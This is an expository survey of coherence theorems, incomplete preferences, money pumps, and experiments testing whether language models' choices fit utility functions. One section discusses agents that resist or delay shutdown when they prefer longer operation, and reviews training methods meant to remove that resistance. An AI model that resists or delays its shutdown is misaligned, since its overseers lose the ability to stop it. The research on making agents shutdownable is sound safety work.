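The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety had often claimed that certain theorems show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none has this conclusion.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
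|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Any link to losses |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar results from other sets of axioms | Any link to losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to bets it is certain to lose | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Preferences and losses |
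| Complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | A reason to be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

The last result comes closest, and Yudkowsky himself calls it the real argument behind his examples. But it doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from the avoidance of losses and overlooked completeness.

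Shah replied with a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move from any situation to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must demand payment to move from Z back to X. Otherwise the three moves would return it to X with less money.

The proof is sound, and Thornley accepts it. He points out that it rules out cycles but doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. The proof also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move. Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition, but he thought the definition odd because a plain English summary seldom lists all of a theorem's assumptions. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

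Even an agent with complete preferences can avoid domination without maximising expected utility, at least in an infinite game. *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives an example, simplified here with invented payoffs. A referee writes down a whole number. The player can refuse to play or name a number, winning $1 if it differs from the referee's and losing $1,000 if it matches.

No number is better than refusing in every case, because each loses if it matches the referee's, so no number dominates refusing. But naming a number has a positive expected value whenever its chance of matching is below 1 in 1,001. At most 1,001 numbers can have a chance of 1 in 1,001 or more, so some number is always worth naming, whatever the player believes, and a player who cares about average winnings never refuses.

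The example depends on the details of the game. With only 100 possible numbers, a player who thought them equally likely would be right to refuse. If the player may name a number at random from a list of 2,000, the average payoff is at least 49 cents whichever number the referee wrote, so refusing looks like a mistake. Incomplete preferences are a more serious problem for the coherence argument because they raise difficulties even without an infinite game.

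### Refusing what is worse than a missed option

An agent with incomplete preferences has not ranked some pairs of options, and adding a small bonus to one of them does not settle the choice. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. In an example adapted from his, A is a Fabergé egg and a dollar, A-minus is the egg alone, and B is a lost wedding album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either of them.

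An agent starts with A, an egg and a dollar. A trader offers to exchange A for B, and then B for A-minus, which is the egg without the dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and lose the dollar.

| First offer | Second offer | Final holding |
|---|---|---|
| refuses B | – | A |
| takes B | refuses A-minus | B |
| takes B | takes A-minus | A-minus |

The pumps against cyclic preferences force the agent to lose, because at each step it prefers the option that leads to the loss. Here the agent can avoid the loss. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A for B, it has turned down A, so it keeps B rather than trade it for A-minus, which is worse than A. It loses nothing by keeping B, because it did not prefer A-minus to B.

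Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows every offer in advance, and it can work backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between C and D, and the rule forbids C because C is worse than A. Choosing D would go against the agent's preferences only if D were worse than C. But then, by transitivity, D would also be worse than A. Both options would be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

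The proof does not extend to cyclic preferences. Once the candidate in the dean's office has given up the full professorship for the assistant post, he cannot take the associate post under the rule, because he ranks it below the full professorship, even though he prefers it to the post he holds. An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore follow the rule without acting against any of them, but an agent with cyclic preferences must sometimes refuse an option it prefers to the one it has.

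Gustafsson, whose book includes this pump, could object that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still get. On this view, the extra dollar that the agent can no longer have should not affect whether it keeps the album. But Gustafsson was asking what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is a prediction of what capable agents will do. A designer can easily give a program a record of the options it has turned down, and an agent that keeps such a record avoids the loss. Thornley's rule is therefore enough to defeat the prediction, even if Gustafsson is right about rationality.

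The rule can fail if the agent doesn't know what it will be offered. Suppose the agent takes the album, someone destroys it, and the agent must then choose between A-minus and something still worse. Both options are worse than A, so the agent needs some other way to choose. Thornley answers that the loss then comes from the agent's ignorance, not from its preferences.

The rule also complicates the test of consistency. An agent that has passed up A always keeps B when offered A-minus, but without that history it might take either. Experimenters who combined the two sets of choices would find that the agent's preferences depended on its past. Resetting the agent's state before every choice removes this effect but hides the rule, so experimenters need to test the agent on both isolated pairs and whole sequences of offers.

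### A toy coherence theorem

Another reply to the critics comes from a "simple toy coherence theorem" about an agent that moves through a series of states. Each action determines the next state with certainty, and the agent's choice can depend on the time and its current state. The theorem involves no traders, and utility depends only on the final state, not on the whole history.

Suppose a robot in one of three rooms, A, B and C, can stay there or move to any other, and only its location at closing time matters. If it always goes to A, its behaviour is best for any values that rank A highest. If it always stays where it is, its behaviour can be best only if all the rooms are equally good, since otherwise it should leave a worse room for a better one. The same is true if it always moves from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, because its last move could end in any of the three rooms, depending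 on where it was, even though it could have chosen any of them.

More generally, if the agent's behaviour is optimal, then whenever it finishes in X and could have finished in Y, X must be worth at least as much as Y. The theorem is that if chains of these comparisons lead from every final state to every other, the behaviour is optimal only when all final states have equal value. Otherwise, it is optimal for some set of unequal values.

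This answers Shah's construction in one respect. If every step could carry its own reward, any behaviour, including going in circles, would be optimal for some set of rewards. If only the final outcome has value, some behaviour is optimal for no goal except complete indifference between outcomes. The theorem is therefore most relevant to agents that act now to bring about distant results. It does not show that an agent cares about such results. Evidence for that would have to come from the agent's training or design.

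The theorem also has an approximate version, which fits what we know about near-equal options. Suppose an agent always ends up within a cent of the best result it could have reached. If its choices among three final states form a cycle, each state can be worth at most a cent less than the one it was chosen over, so no two of the three can differ by more than two cents. A nearly optimal agent can therefore still choose in cycles, but only among options of nearly equal value.

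The theorem assumes that the agent faces no chance events and always knows which state it is in. The proof would fail if the agent had to act on partial information, as foragers and most robots do, because a state would not have a single best achievable value that the agent could act on. The theorem also can't be used to derive probabilities, so it supports much less than expected utility.

The theorem also does not answer the argument from incomplete preferences, because it measures an agent against numerical values for the final states. Consider an agent that sometimes finishes with A and sometimes with B when it could have either, does the same with B and A-minus, and always takes A over A-minus. The first two patterns fit numerical values only if A, B and A-minus are all equal, even though the agent prefers A to A-minus. The theorem therefore counts the agent as pursuing no goal, whereas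 by Thornley's standard it can reliably pursue A over A-minus and never give up A for A-minus.

### Training agents to lack a preference

Some researchers want artificial agents to have incomplete preferences because such agents might be easier to switch off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown, and that otherwise pursues its objectives effectively.

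Indifference about when it shuts down would not be enough to keep an agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent collects coins and is indifferent between five coins with an early shutdown and five with a late one. If the late shutdown comes to offer a sixth coin, the agent will prefer it and have a reason to resist the early one. An agent with a preferential gap between the two would still have no preference after the extra coin was added. It would also have no reason to spend a coin on delaying shutdown, because that would leave it with fewer coins whenever the shutdown came.

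In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley and four colleagues proposed a way to train agents to have such gaps. Carissa Cullen and colleagues continued the work in 2026, building on further theory that Thornley published in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises their approach. The agent should prefer one history to another only if the two are the same length. When histories differ in length, it should choose among the lengths at random, without favouring longer or shorter ones.

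The training uses what Cullen and colleagues call a Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a discount could teach an agent to choose at random. The agent plays two rounds and can make each one short or long. It earns 1 point for collecting all the coins available in a round of the length it chose, however many there are. In the second round, this reward falls to half a point if the agent chooses the same length as before. The agent cannot remember its earlier choice.

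If it chooses a long round with probability p each time, the chance that it repeats itself is p² + (1 − p)², and its average total is

2 − ½(p² + (1 − p)²)

An agent that always chooses long rounds averages 1.5 points, as does one that always chooses short rounds. An agent that can't remember its first choice does best by choosing each length with probability one half, which raises the average to 1.75. If it could remember, it could alternate and earn 2.

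Cullen and colleagues score agents on how evenly they choose among the available lengths (Neutrality) and how well they pursue their goal within each length (Usefulness). According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they trained deep reinforcement-learning agents, which use many-layered neural networks, to score near-optimally on both in gridworlds (simple simulated worlds made of squares). They conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

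The result shows that reward can produce agents that choose well within each length and show no preference between lengths. An even split alone could reflect either a gap or indifference, so the most informative cases are those in which one length offers more coins. If the agent still chooses each length half the time, it has passed the small-bonus test for a gap.

Even then, the agent's behaviour can also be described as maximising reward. In the simplified version, varying the length gives the agent its highest average reward over two rounds. Similarly, the coin-tossing animals' apparent lack of a ranking maximised the growth of their lineage. For someone who wants to switch the agent off, the description matters less than whether the agent still splits its choices evenly outside the gridworlds. It learned to do so in simple worlds under a particular reward, and that training does not determine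 how it will rank unfamiliar outcomes. An experimenter could test this by giving the agent longer tasks, larger bonuses for staying on, and ways to delay shutdown that it never met in training.

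## Tests of consistency in the choices of language models

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question many times in fresh conversations, and so can compare hundreds of options. One research group that did this found that the choices of capable models fit a single utility function well. Another found that no single ranking can explain the choices models make. Both can be right, because predicting which option a model chooses more often is much easier than predicting how often the model chooses that option.

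### From answers to utilities

The usual method starts with a list of options. The experimenter picks two, labels them A and B, and tells the model to reply with only one letter. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world and asked the model which it would prefer. The options included receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth.

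A language model usually draws its answer at random, using probabilities it has calculated for the possible next words, so it may answer A one time and B another. Experimenters therefore repeat each question, reversing the order of the options in half the repetitions because many models favour one letter or position. Some also vary the wording, in case a preference depends on the phrasing. The model's rate of choosing an option is that option's share of the answers across all these repetitions.

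The next step is to fit utilities to these rates. Mazeika and colleagues give each option a mean utility μ and a variance σ². At each choice, both options draw a utility from bell curves with those means and variances, and the model takes the option with the higher draw. The chance that it takes x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the chance is 84 per cent. If x has a variance of 3.5 instead, the chance falls to 69 per cent, although the means are the same.

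Finally, the experimenter predicts the language model's choices for pairs of options left out of the fitting. A prediction counts as correct if the language model more often chose the option with the higher mean.

### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-source and five proprietary models on 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs. They fitted each model's utilities to about 9,000 of these pairs and asked about each pair 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order. An algorithm picked most of the pairs for fitting, favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons. They chose the pairs for the final test at random.

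The utilities for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. Across the models, accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects (a correlation of 0.76).

Cycles became rarer as MMLU scores rose, and Mazeika and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of triples were cyclic in the largest models. The logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.484 for the random program and −1.61 for GPT-4o. Read as base-ten logarithms, these correspond to about 33 and 2.5 per cent. Random choices should produce 25 per cent, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than as exact rates.

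The largest models also gave more one-sided answers. GPT-4o's average confidence, the share of answers that went to the more popular option in each pair, was 90.3 per cent. The random program scored 58.7 per cent rather than 50, because 20 coin tosses rarely split ten to ten. Mazeika and colleagues treat rising confidence as a sign of emerging completeness, but they define completeness by rates of choice, so a model that must always choose cannot violate it. Confidence measures decisiveness, and a model that always chose A over B, B over C and C over A would score 100 per cent.

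The low rate of cycles is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because the outcomes differ so much. If a model's utilities for the 500 outcomes were spread evenly over a range of 100 units of noise, only about one random triple in 850 would have all three outcomes within two units of each other, where cycles are common. A model could therefore be quite inconsistent about near-equal outcomes and still show almost no cycles overall. For the same reason, an accuracy of 92 per cent on random pairs does not measure how well the utilities predict close choices.

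The trend with capability also has more than one possible explanation. Larger models may have less noise in their choices, or their utilities may be further apart. Yamada could not separate these explanations for hungry marmosets either. All five proprietary models date from 2024 or earlier, so the trend may not extend to current models.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles, which are a stricter test of a utility function than choices between guaranteed outcomes. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, for example, they compared the utility inferred from the model's choices with the average of its utilities for $100 and for nothing. The average gap between the two figures was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.87). This suggests that more capable models come closer to following expected utility, but not that they follow it exactly.

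### Order, wording and unstated assumptions

Mazeika and colleagues found that models with no clear preference between two options often gave the same letter regardless of the order of the options. GPT-4o tended to answer A, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it always chose the option listed first. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000.

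Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model is indifferent between two options if, when it has to choose, it answers "A" whichever option is listed first. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and they found that this made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

The improvement is real, but averaging would also help if the models had a bias towards one position. Suppose that the logistic model describes a language model's choices, that x is worth half a unit of noise more than y, and that whichever option comes first gains three units. Without the bias, the language model would choose x 62 per cent of the time. With it, the language model chooses x 97 per cent of the time when x comes first and 8 per cent when it comes second, which averages 52 per cent. The average correctly puts x ahead, but makes a moderate preference look like near-indifference.

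An even split may also reflect a preferential gap, which the small-bonus test could help to distinguish from indifference. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,500 over the car. If it kept answering A at $3,500, it would either have a gap or be ignoring small differences.

To test the effect of wording, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions from English into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request and changed the labels. They also placed questions after long passages of unrelated software work. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed highly correlated under all these changes. This is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on phrasing. But when outcomes range from a coffee mug to global devastation, many neighbouring outcomes could swap places without lowering the correlation much.

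The paper also acknowledges that its questions don't specify what else is true of the world. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured may assign little value to the news that it has been. This makes it hard to compare utilities between models. A single model could also appear inconsistent if its assumptions about the world changed from one question to the next, because the same words would then describe different options.

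### A test for any single ranking

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked at how often models chose each option as well as which one they chose more often. They tested seven models whose weights anyone can download, with 7 billion to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and gave each model four tasks with 50 items.

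| Task | Question |
|---|---|
| Jokes | Which joke is funnier? |
| Moral dilemmas | Which person should a runaway car sacrifice? |
| Cities | Which US city has the greater population? |
| Isotopes | Which isotope has the longer half-life? |

The models compared all 1,225 pairs in each task. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings, two of which gave the model a role, such as professional comedian. They showed each pair equally often in both orders and labelled the items with random letters. They discarded any answer that didn't name one of the two labels.

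They then measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. If that condition requires a model to choose x over z at least 80 per cent of the time, and the model does so only 65 per cent of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. They averaged these shortfalls over all triples, counting triples without a shortfall as zero.

Sampling error alone will produce some shortfall. To estimate how much, the researchers scored each item by its average rate of winning against the other 49, and fitted a curve in which an item's chance of beating another never falls as its score rises relative to the other's. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from this curve. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones.

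They repeated the test separately for each wording and order, making eight conditions per task. The shortfall remained significantly larger than expected in every condition they list. The median excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, when Qwen 3.6 35B compared cities, to 9.2 points, when OLMo 3 7B judged moral dilemmas. The 0.02-point excess is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

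However, separating the two orders does not remove the effect of a position bias. Within each of these conditions, the item with the lower number on the researchers' list came first in every pair or second in every pair. Suppose that items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0, 1.5 and 3, and that the first option shown gains two units. When the lower-numbered item always comes first, the model chooses item 1 over item 2 in 62 per cent of trials, item 2 over item 3 also in 62 per cent, and item 3 over item 1 in 73 per cent. These preferences form a cycle, even though the model has one fixed utility for each item and the same bias in every pair. Combining both orders removes the cycle. The original test combined them, but it also combined the wordings. A better control would average the two orders within each wording.

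The simulated choices are also only an approximation. Suppose six items have utilities 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11. The items at 1 and 2 are as far apart as those at 10 and 11, so in the logistic model the better item wins 73 per cent of the time in both pairs. But the average win rates differ by 15 percentage points in the lower pair and by only 9 in the upper one, so the fitted curve can give different results for the two pairs. This is a reason to trust the large excesses more than the small ones.

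### How good predictions can hide violations

Uncertainty about a single item is enough to violate strong stochastic transitivity without making the model's favourites harder to predict. For example, a model might know the order of 49 cities by population but be unsure about Denver, treating it as the third largest of the 50 in 40 per cent of its answers and as the 41st in the other 60 per cent.

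Suppose two cities, X and the smaller Y, fall between those positions. The model always chooses X over Y, and chooses each of them over Denver 60 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to choose X over Denver every time, so it falls 40 percentage points short. But the ranking X, Y, Denver correctly predicts the more frequent choice in all three pairs.

A single ranking predicts the more frequent choice in all 1,225 pairs, so this model would get a perfect score on the accuracy measure that Mazeika and colleagues used. Strong stochastic transitivity still fails in 703 of the 1,176 triples that include Denver.

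Chawla and colleagues test for strong stochastic transitivity, which they describe as a property of all random utility models. But it can fail when some items have more noise than others, as Mazeika and colleagues' model allows. For example, let x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 8.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their model then chooses x over y 63 per cent of the time and y over z 84 per cent, but x over z only 75 per cent, while strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 84 per cent. Failing the test therefore doesn't rule out a single set of utilities with independent noise.

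A cycle in the underlying majority choices would be stronger evidence, because independent noise of this bell-curve kind cannot produce one. Chawla and colleagues report that GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Fifty items make 19,600 triples, so finding one such case is not surprising. The controls they tabulate measure strong stochastic transitivity and a related multiplicative condition, not whether majority cycles are more common than expected by chance.

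### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, like the choices of the supervisor who preferred different meeting places on different days. They suggest that a model holds several perspectives because it is trained on text by millions of authors and then on feedback from many people.

The mixture model allows up to five sets of scores. For each choice, set k applies with probability πₖ. The choice is then a fair coin toss with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the logistic model with that set's scores. The coin toss allows for questions on which a language model's response describes its choice as random.

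To summarise the results, Chawla and colleagues calculate an effective number of rankings, which depends on how evenly the choices are spread among them:

effective number = exp(−sum of πₖ ln πₖ)

The measure is 1 when one ranking accounts for every choice, and 3 when three rankings account for a third each. The mixture fitted to people's answers to the moral dilemmas had three rankings, with weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, which gives 2.57.

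| Model | Moral dilemmas | Isotopes | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Asterisks mark four fits that converged poorly, meaning the computer's search had not settled on a reliable answer. All four suggest more than one ranking. Of the other 24 fits, 15 clearly suggest more than one.

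In the moral dilemmas, the most common human ranking gave priority to children and pregnant women, and the next most common gave priority to people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled the most common human one (a correlation of 0.68). Gemma 3 12B, an older Google model, had two main rankings, and neither matched either of the human ones. One of them favoured saving pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers, which is hard to see as a coherent moral view.

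Chawla and colleagues then held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their choice rates. The mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did. It improved predictions most for isotopes and moral dilemmas, and little or not at all for cities and jokes. They attribute the small gains to the models having close to one ranking on those tasks, but by their own estimates, nine of the 14 fits for cities and jokes clearly have more than one.

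The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. The choices of OLMo 3 7B between isotopes had one of the largest excess shortfalls, 7.7 percentage points, but the estimated number of rankings was exactly one. A single ranking in this model always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it cannot explain the excess. Gemma 4 31B showed the same mismatch on moral dilemmas, with an excess of 3.3 points.

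At the other extreme, three estimates are close to the maximum of five. When Chawla and colleagues applied their method to simulated data, it recovered the rankings less accurately when there were really five. An estimate near the limit could mean that the language model has even more rankings, or that the mixture is fitting some other pattern. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish mixtures from noise that is correlated between items. They also compared the mixture only with models that have one utility per item, not with attribute-by-attribute rules like Tversky's.

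A more direct test would be to ask a language model to rank six or seven items in a single answer, and to repeat the request many times. If the model has two complete rankings, its answers should fall into two groups. If it is unsure about only one item, that item's position should change from answer to answer while the others stay in the same order.

### Cities, isotopes and plural values

Plural values cannot explain the inconsistencies about cities and isotopes, because these questions have factual answers. People's values affect whom they think a car should sacrifice, but not whether Denver has more people than Chicago. The correct order of cities by population is transitive, so a model that knew all the populations would have no cycles.

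Chawla and colleagues attribute these results to persistent confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. Qwen 2.5 14B was similarly inconsistent about Louisville. For isotopes, the researchers suggest that models with partial knowledge switch between several mistaken orders, while those with almost no knowledge settle on one uninformative order.

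This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the results on values harder to interpret. If confusion about facts can look like a mixture of rankings, then a mixture in a model's moral choices is not enough to show that it holds several sets of values. The model might be unsure what a description implies, or unable to place one kind of person in a ranking. The human results are easier to interpret because they combine answers from many people, who do disagree.

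This is why the factual tasks are useful as a control. The excess shortfalls were usually larger for moral dilemmas than for cities, so factual confusion may not be the only cause. But OLMo 3 7B had similar excesses for moral dilemmas (9.2 points) and isotopes (7.7 points).

### Do the failures involve near-equal items?

Chawla and colleagues did not group the violations by the size of the gap between items, so their results don't show whether violations are more common when the items are nearly equal. They did exclude some cities with similar populations, skipping any whose population was within 3,000 of the last one selected.

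They found that failures cluster on particular items. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, 13.8 per cent of the triples involving Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7 per cent. Elsewhere they give this model's violation rate for cities as 42 per cent and do not explain the discrepancy, so the contrast between Denver and the other cities is more informative than either rate.

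A model that alternates between ranking Denver third and 41st in population will choose it about half the time against many cities, just as it would if their populations were nearly equal. Researchers could distinguish this confusion from ordinary errors between close options by comparing the violations with the true differences in population. Ordinary errors should mainly affect cities of similar size, while confusion about Denver should affect comparisons with both much larger and much smaller cities.

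### Choosing between investments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments described by their expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. In one example, option A has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, while option B has an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The choice depends on how much the investor dislikes risk, so neither option is the correct answer.

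For open-weight models, the researchers could read the score the model gives each possible answer before choosing one. The model converts these scores into probabilities using the logistic formula, where d is the difference between the scores divided by a setting called temperature. With a difference of 2, the model chooses the higher-scoring option 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 73 per cent at a temperature of 2. For proprietary models, the researchers had to estimate the scores from repeated answers.

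This formula makes every choice from a single menu look like utility plus noise, so it doesn't show that the model has stable preferences. The scores could change whenever the prompt does. Buchanan and Foster therefore compared choices across prompts, using six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | the answer is one of the options offered |
| Reflexivity | the same investment gets the same score under a different label |
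| Monotonicity | higher return and lower risk are better |
| Transitivity | choices between pairs fit one ranking |
| Continuity | small changes in return or risk have gradual effects |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged |

Their completeness condition measures whether a model follows instructions, and is unrelated to preferential gaps. Their version of independence is the constant-ratio rule.

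The models scored almost perfectly on monotonicity, continuity and transitivity, and worst on reflexivity and independence. Moving an investment to another position could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models rank options fairly consistently but that the strength of their preferences varies, which becomes visible only when a model is nearly indifferent between two options. Suppose a decoy lowers option A's score by one unit relative to option B's. If A was ahead by 4 units, its share of choices against B falls from 98 to 95 per cent, which few experimenters would notice. If A was ahead by 0.5, its share falls from 62 to 38 per cent, and the preference reverses.

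The near-perfect transitivity is notable because these options differ in two attributes, and rules that compare such options one attribute at a time can produce cycles. But both attributes are exact numbers, so a model can combine them with a simple formula, such as the return minus a multiple of the squared standard deviation. There is no such formula for jokes or moral dilemmas. Intransitivity also has more practical consequences here than it did for starlings. Buchanan and Foster point out that if someone delegates their investments to a model with cyclic preferences, a trader could use a money pump to take that person's money.

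### Choosing within a budget

Researchers can also give a model a budget and ask how much of each good it would buy. Unlike choices between single items, these tests show how the model trades off quantities of different goods.

Suppose that a model has $10 to spend on apples and oranges and makes two choices at different prices.

| Choice | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
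| First | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges |
| Second | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges |

At the first prices, two apples and four oranges would have cost only $8, leaving $2 for more fruit, so the model's choice of four apples and two oranges implies that it prefers that bundle. At the second prices, four apples and two oranges would have cost only $8, so its choice of two apples and four oranges implies the opposite preference. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both choices.

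One purchase is revealed preferred to another if the agent chose it when the other cost no more. The relation extends through chains, so if P is revealed preferred to Q and Q to R, then P is revealed preferred to R. The generalised axiom of revealed preference requires that if P is revealed preferred to R, the agent never buys R when P would have cost less. A finite set of choices satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function that increases with the quantity of each good can explain it.

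Economists also measure how serious a violation is. In the example, the conflict disappears if we count one purchase as preferred to another only when the other would have cost less than 80 per cent of the budget, so the score is 0.8 out of 1. If the cheaper purchase had cost $9.90 in both cases, the score would be 0.99. By this measure, a mistake between purchases with nearly equal costs is minor, whereas a count of cycles would be the same for both mistakes.

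According to Mazeika and colleagues, earlier experiments of this kind found that language models can act rationally in small, constrained tasks, but used only a few budget scenarios. The number and choice of budgets matter because even a model that buys at random can pass some tests. If everything it can afford in one choice is also affordable with money to spare in the other, the two choices can never violate the axiom.

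A model can also pass the test by following a simple rule that ignores what the goods are. For example, a model that always spends half its money on apples and half on oranges satisfies the axiom at any prices, because its choices maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of oranges. Experimenters can detect such a rule by changing the goods while keeping the prices and budgets fixed, since a model with preferences about the goods themselves should then buy different amounts.

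## Whether a language model's stated preferences guide what it does

Consistent answers to hypothetical questions do not show that a language model is trying to bring anything about. Suppose a program always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. Its choices would never form a cycle, and an experimenter could predict all of them. The program maximises something in the economists' sense, but only when it answers questions of this form. If it also controlled a bank account, its alphabetical choices would not tell us how it would spend the money.

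Biologists infer an animal's preferences from choices that have consequences for the animal. A marmoset that chooses the banana eats it, and a starling that picks the poorer key gets less food. When a language model chooses a fall in global poverty over a kayak, its choice produces neither outcome. The model's ranking may reflect goals that guide the rest of its behaviour, or only what people tend to write about such outcomes. To find out which, an experimenter has to link the ranked outcomes to something else the model does.

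### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when a good result would bring about something they prefer. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes in four domains. In three domains, each outcome was a number of lives saved among followers of a religion, members of an animal species or people of a country. The fourth domain was policies, such as a $2 trillion Green New Deal or a total ban on abortion. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for each model and domain using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent in every case. Within a religion, species or country, they also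 rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. According to the prompt, each piece was a competition entry, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. For each comparison, a model wrote two pieces on the same subject, one with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking at stake and the other with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without seeing which outcome was at stake.

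There were 8,400 comparisons, 75 for each combination of model, task and domain. Pieces written for preferred outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage for the preferred outcome.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether anything else in the prompt could change the quality of the writing.

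| First piece | Second piece | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Preferred outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better essays and the judges could recognise the improvement. Neither larger differences in utility nor letting the models reason before writing gave preferred outcomes an advantage. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7 per cent for preferred outcomes, 59.5 per cent for dispreferred ones and 57.3 per cent when no outcome was at stake.

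The experiment cannot exclude a small effect. The judges left more than half of the main comparisons tied, and the analysis dropped those ties. But any effect on quality must be small compared with the effect of asking for more effort.

### Why the promises made no difference

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual questions about preferences do not reveal "desires" of the kind that move animals to act. They say a model can rank outcomes consistently when asked, without the ranking affecting how hard it works.

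Another possibility is that the models did not believe the promise. A person who doubted that the sponsor existed would write equally well for any outcome. The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, training a model not to assist with harm could make it write worse whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, whether or not it expects the harm to happen. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the harmful text and adding that the sponsor has withdrawn. If the writing improved, that would indicate that the models' expectations affect how well they write.

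The models may also have learned to do every task equally well. Training rewards a good essay, but no sponsor pays out during training, so extra effort for a favoured cause brings no extra reward. An appeal for effort is different because it is an instruction, and training rewards following instructions. The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the task, which might have led a model that follows instructions closely to ignore the sponsor.

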